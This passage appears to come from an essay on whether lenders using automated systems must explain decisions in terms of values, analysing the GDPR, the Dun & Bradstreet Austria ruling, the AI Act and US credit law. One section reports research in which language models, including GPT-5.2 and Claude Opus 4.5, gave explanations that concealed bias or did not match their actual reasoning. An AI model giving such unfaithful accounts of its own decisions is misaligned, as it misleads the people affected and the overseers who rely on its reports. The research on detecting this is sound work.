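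| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, including others' reactions (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information kept back | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Departure from an agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The gain in privacy is clear, while the two-point rise in acceptance is statistically significant but small. When Tzeng and colleagues gave each agent's main value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, Exanna still had the highest acceptance, at 63%, but its lead over sharing everything was no longer significant. Some of the improvement in payoffs came from agents changing what they did. Those that cared about freedom met more disapproval at first and then learned to depart from their goals more often. Because the agents accept reasons by a fixed rule, the results don't show how people would react.

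A bigger concern is that the method can leave out relevant risks. Tzeng and colleagues note that when two agents who both care about freedom meet, the one giving reasons won't mention the risk of infection. That risk still matters to the listener's health, whatever the listener values. Similarly, if a lender and an applicant both cared only about access to credit, neither might mention that the applicant was likely to default. Tzeng and colleagues use the example of leaving out a skin condition that makes masks painful. Privacy is a good reason for that omission, but not for leaving out a danger to the person asking.

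### Giving credit to the wrong value

The simulation had only two values, and Tzeng and colleagues say that real situations may involve more intertwined ones. This is a problem for any method that names the value behind a decision. The lender that ranks accuracy first and access last grants the loan, and the argument for granting it promotes access. If a program reported the winning argument's value, the applicant would read that the lender had acted to widen access, which it ranks last. Accuracy made the difference, because without argument c this lender would have refused.

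Testing what happens without each value doesn't always work either. Suppose a system refuses a loan to anyone with 3 or more points against them, and a high risk of default adds 3 points to protect the borrower and 3 to protect the lender's capital. Removing either value leaves 3 points and the same refusal, so removing one at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. Averaging each value's effect over the orders in which the values can be added, as SHAP does with features, would give each half the credit, but the clearest report would be that either value was enough alone. If the lender mentioned only the borrower's protection, its explanation would be true but misleading.

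### When a language model supplies the values

Someone wrote the values into these systems, so there is a record to check. Most deployed models, including those that predict loan default, have no such record. A language model can produce a fluent explanation in terms of values for almost any decision, whether or not those values influenced it.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the indirect tests can disagree. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compares the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that changed the answer when an automated editor altered them. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the bias that had influenced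 the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

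gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they would gain 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations another model wrote for the same answer. This suggests that models contain some information about their own decision process that outsiders lack.

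An explanation in terms of values can still mislead. In one of the questions about whom a car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. Overall, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models.

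They suspect that most of the failures come from models' difficulty in describing how they use complicated information, not from hidden prejudice, though either would mislead the person the decision is about. In the questions about income, for example, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex and race didn't.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a more direct test on small open models. Each model chose among several films or people from short profiles, then named something missing from a profile it had rejected, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one set of three models, the odds of the choice changing were about 3.6 times as high with this sentence as with an irrelevant one of similar length. A second set of three models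 showed no clear effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

These were factual reasons, which are easier to test than values. If a model refuses a loan because the applicant hasn't proved their income, someone can add the proof and run the model again. "To protect you from debt" doesn't name a missing fact, but one can still change the case so that the stated value and the most likely alternative favour different decisions. Suppose the state guarantees the loan, so the lender can't lose money, but the applicant still owes all of it to the state after a default. A model that was protecting the applicant should still refuse. If it now grants the loan, it was probably protecting the lender. Someone would need to repeat this with many applicants, because even irrelevant changes to the input can change a model's answer. In Rastogi's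 tests, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the profile the model had criticised than when added to one it hadn't mentioned.

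## What the law requires an explanation to contain

EU law requires a lender to explain how it actually reached an automated decision, so a lender that cites a value it never acted on may be breaking the law as well as misleading the applicant. It is less clear whether the explanation ever has to mention values.

### The GDPR's wording

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the deployer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract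 or on consent, it has to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Recital 71 of the GDPR includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, though Article 22 doesn't mention one. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 are binding, but their wording is vaguer.

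| Provision | When it matters | What the controller has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When the controller collects someone's data, or soon after it gets them from somebody else | The fact that it makes automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and likely consequences for the person |
| Article 15 | When the person asks | The same information, and a copy of their data |
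| Article 22 | When there is a decision to dispute | A chance to involve a human, respond and contest |
| Recital 71 (not binding) | When there is a decision to dispute | An explanation of the decision |

Read literally, Articles 13 to 15 require facts about how the system works and how it may affect people. The requirement closest to values is a separate duty to state the purposes of using the data and, if the controller relies on its own "legitimate interests", what those are. A lender can usually meet this duty with "to assess your creditworthiness" and "to limit our losses from bad debts". The second phrase states something the lender cares about, but it concerns the use of data in general and doesn't explain any particular refusal.

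### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on "the logic involved" is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK couldn't tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The judgment became final, and CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce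 it. The city replied that D&B had done enough, although D&B had told her nothing new since the judgment, so she went to court again.

D&B had also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, even though the profile behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

People learn little from being told that a decision used "equal weighting". Suppose an agency turns a person's age, address and sex into values from 0 to 100 and averages them.

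| | Age | Address | Sex | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Customer 2 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The agency weights the three factors equally for both customers, but it gives them different numbers of points for their particular address or sex. An explanation that mentions only "equal weighting" leaves out those points.

The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

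- the personal data that D&B had used to build its factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, for instance)

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check what she was told by comparing her score with others that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), adds in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable profiles, without anonymisation.

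The list contains only facts. With all of them, CK could have recalculated her score and caught any false statement about how D&B had reached it. But she still wouldn't have known why anyone thought a person's sex or address should affect whether they can get a phone contract.

### What the Court decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" when a controller uses their data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

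The Court began with the wording, which differs between languages. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information, and the Spanish significant information. The English "meaningful" can mean either understandable or worth having. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It did the same with "logic", where the Czech version uses a word meaning "procedure" and the Polish version uses one meaning "principles".

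The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. On this basis, and with support from Recital 71, it found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, which largely ended the scholars' argument.

An explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough on its own, though the Court didn't rule on each item. The controller has to describe its procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how it used them. The controller has this duty even if its system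 is complicated.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which deployers can produce without examining the model's internals. But such an explanation wouldn't have resolved the contradiction in CK's case. The Court said that if D&B's actual profile of her differed from the score it had sent her, D&B also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile.

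The phrase "actually applied" rules out plausible accounts of a procedure the controller didn't use. CK might still be unable to tell a true account from a false one, since the Court didn't give her a general right to enough information to recalculate her score. A data protection authority is better placed to tell, because it can demand all the information it needs from the controller.

The ruling also leaves a gap between what the agency can explain and what the company using its score decided. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. This stops an agency from saying that it only calculates scores while its client says that it has no model to explain. But D&B could explain only its own score, and any reason for demanding a particular level of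 creditworthiness for a 10-euro contract would have been the phone company's.

### Could "principles" include values?

A lender that refuses people who can't afford the repayments is applying a principle in the ordinary sense of the word, and that principle serves the value of protecting people from debt. The Court's reasoning gives some support to an interpretation that includes such values. The Court says that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, and those reasons could include why the lender counts an applicant's postcode at all. It also cites official guidelines under which controllers should find simple ways of describing "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching" a decision, and a rationale could well include a value.

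However, the guidelines use "or", so a controller may apparently give the criteria and leave out the rationale. The word "principles" also counts against the wider interpretation. In the judgment, it translates the Polish *zasady*, which can equally mean rules, and the Court used it to explain "logic". People talk about the principles on which an engine works without suggesting that the engine has values. The principles in question are also those that the controller applied "by automated means" to someone's data. A committee may have chosen a threshold of 0.5 because it was worried about its capital, but the software applies only the threshold.

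The most serious difficulty for the wider interpretation is the Court's remark that the Vienna court "could" accept information about how different data would have changed the result. A statement such as "You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years" contains no values, so it could never be enough if every explanation had to include them. Supporters of the wider interpretation can reply that the Court said only "could", and that it was discussing whether such information is clear, not whether it is complete. But a court would be unlikely to recommend an example that left out something compulsory.

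In general, the GDPR probably doesn't require controllers to report the values behind their systems. The answer should be different when the software itself applies values. Suppose a lender's program ranks protection from debt above access to credit, as in value-based argumentation, and refuses an applicant because of that ranking. The ranking is a principle the lender actually applied, and an explanation that omits it would leave out the reason for the refusal.

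A lender that uses an ordinary model to predict default can still choose to disclose its values. But it shouldn't claim motives it never had, because the GDPR requires it to use people's data fairly and transparently.

### Trade secrets

D&B's main defence was secrecy. In EU law, information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it, it is commercially valuable because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austrian courts regard scoring algorithms as trade secrets, and an Austrian statute said that, as a rule, people had no right of access if access would compromise a trade secret.

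The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow a rule like this, because the rule settles in advance a question that authorities and courts have to decide case by case. A controller that thinks the information contains a trade secret or someone else's personal data has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR's recitals add that secrecy shouldn't lead a controller to withhold all information.

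This is a sensible compromise, since the authority's staff have a duty of secrecy and can check whether the controller's account is true. But, as the Vienna court recognised, the person loses detail they might need to challenge the decision and has to rely on somebody else's check. Under this compromise, CK's comparison with 25 other customers would probably have gone to the authority or the court.

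A trade secret is more likely to cover the number a lender assigns to a value than the value itself, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for saying nothing about values. A competitor gains little from learning that a lender wants to keep people out of debt. It might gain something from learning that the lender treats a default as exactly four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, because it could then work out which customers the lender turns away. But applicants also need that number if they want to dispute how the lender applies its values.

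### "The main elements of the decision taken"

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a second right to an explanation, in Article 86. A person has this right if:

1. a deployer made a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply
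2. the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way
3. they consider that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The deployer then has to give "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring that stops people getting a loan, software that sorts job applications, and the scoring of exams. It also says that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

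Article 86 applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. If a loan officer reads a risk score and refuses the loan, the lender has to say what part the score played. It might say that the officer refuses everyone who scores above 0.5 without further thought, or that the officer treated the score as one consideration among several. These are factual claims about how the officer uses the score, and neither a feature attribution nor a counterfactual would supply them.

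"Main elements" is harder to interpret. For the refused applicant, the elements might be:

- the facts that mattered most, such as two recent defaults and an income of 900 euros a month
- the loan officer's reason, which was that someone with this record probably wouldn't repay
- the policy behind the limit, which was to keep people out of debts they can't repay

The first item almost certainly counts. The second should too, at least when a person made the decision, because their reason is one of the decision's main elements. The case for the third is weaker, because the lender adopted its policy long before the applicant applied, and the Act refers to elements of "the decision taken", not of the rules behind it. But if an officer had to choose between protecting this applicant and giving them access to credit, the choice between those values would be part of the decision.

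Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers from agentliability-eu, describes the article as adding to the GDPR, which is true of decisions with a human involved. But the GDPR has provided much of the same right for fully automated decisions since CK's case. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit also requires member states to ensure that loan applicants can get an explanation of automated creditworthiness assessments, including the logic and risks involved. Article 86 may therefore matter less for loans than it seems to.

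### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In 2026, EU lawmakers were working on two sets of changes to digital law, both known as the Digital Omnibus. The one on AI has passed as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is outside the postponed part of the AI Act, so on paper that right has applied since 2 August 2026.

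A lender could argue that it doesn't owe an explanation yet. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, so Article 86 would have nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could answer that the annex list Article 86 refers to is already public, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

The lender could also rely on a transitional rule. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption extends to Article 86, so a lender that keeps the same model might never owe anyone an explanation under that article. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.) A critic could reply that the rule is mainly meant to spare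 companies from redesigning and recertifying existing products, and a lender can explain a refusal without doing either. That is a reasonable reading of the rule's purpose, but the wording doesn't easily support it.

Postponing the other duties also makes the right difficult to use. As agentliability-eu points out, deployers are supposed to get the information they need for an explanation from the provider's instructions for use, but the duty to supply those instructions doesn't apply until December 2027. A deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them doesn't apply until then either, so an applicant could have a right to an explanation of the software's role without anyone having to tell them that software was used.

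Guidelines on Article 86 would help, but the Act doesn't specifically require the Commission to write them. The Omnibus did add deployers' general duties to the list of subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines.

The other Omnibus, on data protection, is still a proposal. The Commission published it in November 2025 with a new version of Article 22, which the Council, representing the member states, seems to have rejected. The Council's first draft dropped the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, Agence Europe reports in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced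 it in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations couldn't start until the European Parliament had a position too, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still called the GDPR changes "planned" on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The version of Article 22 that the Court interpreted for CK therefore remains in force.

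### Specific reasons in American credit law

American law has an older and simpler rule for loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell them they can ask for these. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the qualifying score.

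A refused applicant might read the reasons "delinquent past credit obligations" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". These reasons are more useful than "equal weighting", and an applicant whose file contains somebody else's default would spot the mistake immediately.

Under Regulation B, the "reasons" a lender must give are the factors that lowered the applicant's score. According to the official commentary, the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. So the lender has to give causes of the decision but needn't explain why anyone thought they favoured a refusal.

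Even a list of factors involves choices. The commentary accepts more than one way to identify the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
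| Repayment history | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Income | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Time in job | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 90 | 80 |

Compared with everyone, the applicant loses 30 points on repayment history and 15 on income, so repayment history is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, the applicant loses 15 points on repayment history and 20 on income, so income is the main reason. The second comparison is probably more helpful to someone who wants to know what separates them from people who got a loan.

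The American rule demands less than the Court of Justice does, because it requires a list of factors, while the Court requires a description of the procedure. But under the American rule, lenders know what to write, and regulators can easily check whether they have written it.

### Values that the law leaves undefined

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires a deployer to justify a decision to the person it affects, although some scholars have proposed such a duty. Both laws nevertheless rely on values throughout. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act's first article lists among its aims "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Omnibus describes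 the banned practices as contradicting "certain Union values".

The EU's founding treaty lists those values, which include human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality and the rule of law, but doesn't define or rank them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is more specific, but its rights can conflict. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan can invoke the right to non-discrimination or data protection, and the lender can invoke its freedom to conduct a business.

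Courts deal with such conflicts through proportionality, which requires a measure limiting someone's right to be suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive for what it achieves. Under the GDPR's recitals, data protection isn't an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights in this way. This gives courts a procedure but doesn't settle how much each right should count. In CK's case, the Court of Justice said who had to balance her interest in an explanation against D&B's interest in secrecy, but didn't do the balancing itself, so two competent judges could follow its instructions and let her see different amounts of information.

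The word "fair" is just as open to interpretation. The GDPR requires controllers to process personal data fairly but doesn't specify which conception of fairness applies when two groups of borrowers have different default rates and the conceptions conflict. EU equality law goes further. It treats a neutral-looking rule as indirect discrimination if the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A lender whose rule has this effect must justify it to a court, including by giving an aim that the court considers legitimate, but only after somebody has shown the disadvantage. An applicant who was refused a loan will seldom have the figures to show it.

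The AI Omnibus makes those figures easier for lenders to collect. It allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. This permission creates no obligation to look for such bias, and the Omnibus doesn't specify how to measure it. A lender could therefore test its decisions only against a measure of fairness they already meet, and truthfully report that it found no bias by that measure.

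## What counts as compliance when values are disputed

Sooner or later, a lender that has to follow these laws must write to somebody. Suppose the applicant with two recent defaults asks why the lender refused the loan. The lender could send only facts:

> Our software refused your application automatically. It used your payment record, income and employment to estimate the risk that you won't repay. The estimate was 80%, and we refuse everyone above 50%. Your two defaults in the past year raised it most, your income of 900 euros a month raised it a little less, and your stable job lowered it. With no defaults in the past year and an income of 1,200 euros, you would have got the loan. The software can be wrong, since about one in five people with your estimate would have repaid. You can correct your data, give us your side and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

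It could send a fuller letter, which adds the value the limit serves, a definition and a measure:

> We set the 50% limit to protect people from debts they can't repay. We count a borrower as unable to repay if they miss three payments in a row within a year. Last year we lent to 500 people with a risk between 40% and 50%, and 225 of them were unable to repay by this measure.

Or it could leave out the facts and mention only values:

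> We believe in fair and responsible lending, and we never want a loan to put a customer in difficulty. For this reason we can't offer you a loan at the moment.

The table shows whether the letters meet four legal standards. One is the EU's consumer credit directive. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, considers it the central provision for loans, ahead of Article 86 of the AI Act.

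| Standard | Facts only | Facts and value | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice: the procedure and principles actually applied | Probably meets it | Probably meets it | Fails, because it names no data and no procedure |
| Consumer credit directive: the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | Probably meets it | Probably meets it | Fails, because it doesn't mention any processing |
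| AI Act, if it applies: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably meets it | Probably meets it | Fails, because it doesn't mention a system |
| American credit law: specific, principal reasons | Meets it | Meets it | Fails, because "responsible lending" isn't specific |

Someone whose file contained another person's defaults couldn't discover the mistake from the values-only letter. Similar wording does appear in official guidance. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, in which a lender explains that credit scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions". But the lender in that example must also be able to explain the score and its rationale, so such phrases can only supplement the facts.

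The fuller letter goes beyond what any of the four standards expressly requires, and it gives people more to object to. If the applicant missed three payments while ill and has since caught up, they can deny that this was ever a debt they couldn't repay. A consumer group could point out that the figures cover only people who got loans, not those the lender refused, who may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. And if the lender set the limit to protect its capital, the letter's claim about the limit's purpose is false. A cautious lender will therefore send the factual letter, and applicants will rarely see the fuller one unless the law requires it.

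### The case for requiring a justification

In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) think lawyers have argued too much about explanations. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and finds a report on the forces that loosened the wheel and the particles in the barrier that hit the car. The report may all be true, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car the month before.

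They see a similar evasion in an imaginary tool that lets Facebook users change their recorded sex, location or interest in cats and watch their News Feed change. Users would learn what affects their feed but not why Facebook ranks posts mainly by engagement and relevance. Likewise, the applicant learns from the factual letter that 1,200 euros and a clean year would have been enough, but not why the lender set those requirements.

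Gillis and Simons argue that the law should above all make institutions accountable. A king who fears rebellion may treat his subjects well, but he isn't accountable to them, because he doesn't owe them reasons. Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify themselves mainly to regulators, who have powers of oversight, because individuals struggle to understand even simple disclosures and one borrower has little power over a bank. On this view, the fuller letter has the right content, but its most important reader would be a regulator who can inspect the lender's records.

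The crash supports their argument less well than it seems to. The answer might be that a mechanic forgot to tighten the bolts. That would explain the crash without justifying anything, and it is what the driver needs to sue. So the example mainly shows that an explanation has to be at a useful level. The driver would also feel cheated if Ford gave its answer only to a regulator. The News Feed is a better example because nothing has gone wrong there, and only a reason for the design would answer the users' question.

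Górski wants applicants themselves to receive a justification. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to give reasons and can't just report what the expert decided. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from these to the refusal. Górski thinks a list of a model's weights would be useless to a borrower. He also cites in support the consumer credit directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic.

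The directive offers little support. The effect of a score on a decision is a fact, and the factual letter already includes it. The kind of justification Górski describes might not mention values either. A lender could cite its own lending terms and its legal duty to check that borrowers can repay. That might satisfy a lawyer, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the limit is 50%.

The comparison with judges is also imperfect, because an appeal court can review a judge's reasons, while usually nobody reviews a lender's. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with logical rules as support because the models sometimes invent facts. But under the Court of Justice's standard, the lender would still have to describe what it actually did, so a justification could only supplement the factual letter.

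### The case for keeping to facts

Since people disagree about values, perhaps the lender should leave its own values out of the letter. An applicant who thinks debt is a private matter, one who thinks lenders are too lax and one who suspects racism can all judge the same facts by their own standards. A paragraph about the lender's idea of protection would help them less, and it might persuade some of them to accept a refusal they should challenge.

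Huang and Grote come closest to this position. They define contestability as giving people information on which to base a demand that the decision maker revoke a decision. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to win it. They distinguish contestability from justifying the use of the system as a whole.

| Ground | Example | What the person needs to know |
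|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests | That better test results would have got him an interview, and that his illness hadn't affected his earlier work |
| Poor fit | A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue | That his diet led to the prediction, and that his blood disorder tends to give him too much iron, not too little |
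| Wrong data | A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an incorrect debt-to-income ratio | What the bank has on file |

Of the three cases, only Behm's is real. None of the people involved disputes what the system is for, so the factual letter might seem to be enough.

But people who claim to be exceptions to a rule need to know its purpose. Yaojun can argue that the usual link between vegan diets and fatigue doesn't apply to him, because everybody knows the model is meant to predict fatigue. The loan applicant's defaults came from an illness that is now over. The illness is relevant if the limit exists to keep out people who won't repay, but it may not be if the lender refuses recent defaulters partly to discourage other borrowers from defaulting. The applicant can tell from the fuller letter which argument is worth making. Huang and Grote's definition allows for this because it covers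 any useful information, not just information about how the model works.

A letter can also give facts that don't answer the recipient's question. The statement about defaults and income helps someone who wants to apply again. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision would have been different for a person of another race or sex. Testing each characteristic separately isn't enough, because a model might accept an applicant only if she were both white and a man. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 3 for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

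No lender will put 1,023 statements in a letter. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They leave open how much of this is worth providing.

State and colleagues tested whether the facts that current methods provide are enough for lawyers. They contacted about 30 legal experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour. In the questionnaire, the experts played a bank's legal adviser. The bank's model was right about 82% of the time, and the bank refused loans when the risk score was 0.5 or higher. Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of a single refusal.

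| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP chart, one refusal | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| Counterfactual examples | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| If-then rules | 4 | No or unsure | Opinions varied |

One expert thought the counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy" but found it hard to imagine anyone using them to assess discrimination. The experts gave much the same answers whether or not the model had been wrong about the applicant.

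Nine people can't represent the legal profession, and they judged charts, tables and rules rather than a plain letter. The study also doesn't show that adding values would have helped, since none of the explanations included any. The experts may have needed more facts, such as how often the model was wrong about different groups.

### When the lender chooses what to disclose

A letter can be entirely true and still be slanted in the lender's favour. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Engineers debugging a model together are in a cooperative setting because they all want an accurate explanation. In an adversarial setting, the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A refused applicant wants grounds for a challenge, and the lender would prefer there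 to be none. Yet the lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the people with whom the method compares the applicant.

Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction about one person from 12 features. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the credit, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth feature highest. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for its output. A lender can therefore pick the most convenient explanation without lying. Because a refused applicant may get only one letter, the lender may also have less reason to be honest than people who deal with each other for years and could lose each other's trust.

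Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Anyone who doesn't want deployers to have so much discretion should insist on models that are simple enough to understand directly or constrained in some other way.

A lender that explains its values can also choose how to define them. Suppose it followed up with the 500 borrowers who received the fuller letter and counted three things.

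| What counts as a debt someone can't repay | Borrowers, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The borrower is still behind at the end of the year | 120 |
| The borrower misses three payments in a row | 225 |
| The borrower misses three payments in a row, or avoids this only by falling behind on rent or bills | 340 |

The lender could quote the 340 to convince a refused applicant that loans near the limit are dangerous, and the 120 to convince a regulator that its lending is safe. With four explanation methods and three definitions, it would have 12 true letters to choose from. Switching to a simple model would remove the choice of method but not the choice of definition.

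On the other hand, a definition is easier to question than a method. Anyone who reads "three payments in a row" can ask why it isn't two, but a SHAP chart doesn't show what another method would have produced. As with the benefits agency's fraud targets, it would help to fix one definition in advance. The lender should then use it with both applicants and regulators. A regulator could check this by comparing a sample of letters with the lender's official reports.

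Later work has examined the incentive problem for explanation methods. In the questionnaire by State and colleagues, the experts didn't think any of the explanations created a conflict of interest between bank and customer. In the interviews they disagreed, and one saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The questionnaire result is weak evidence that the problem is small, because the experts answered it as the bank's adviser and the study assumed that the bank gave truthful explanations voluntarily.

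Huang and Grote take the problem more seriously. They discuss a proposal by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who call the selective use of explanations "explanation hacking" and would require the explanation that best helps people understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough, because an applicant who would have got the loan if they were of another race should be able to use that fact even if race wasn't the main reason for the refusal. They propose letting applicants query the model, which takes some of the choice of explanation away from the lender. This wouldn't help with definitions, though, since querying the model can't reveal what the lender means by "protection".

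### Settling the values beforehand

If lenders can't be trusted to choose the definition of unpayable debt, someone else could choose it before lenders make any decisions. A standards body could set one definition for every lender, or the people affected could help choose it. Applicants could then compare lenders, and nobody could change the definition after seeing the results. Refused applicants also wouldn't have to start a debate about values while looking for another loan.

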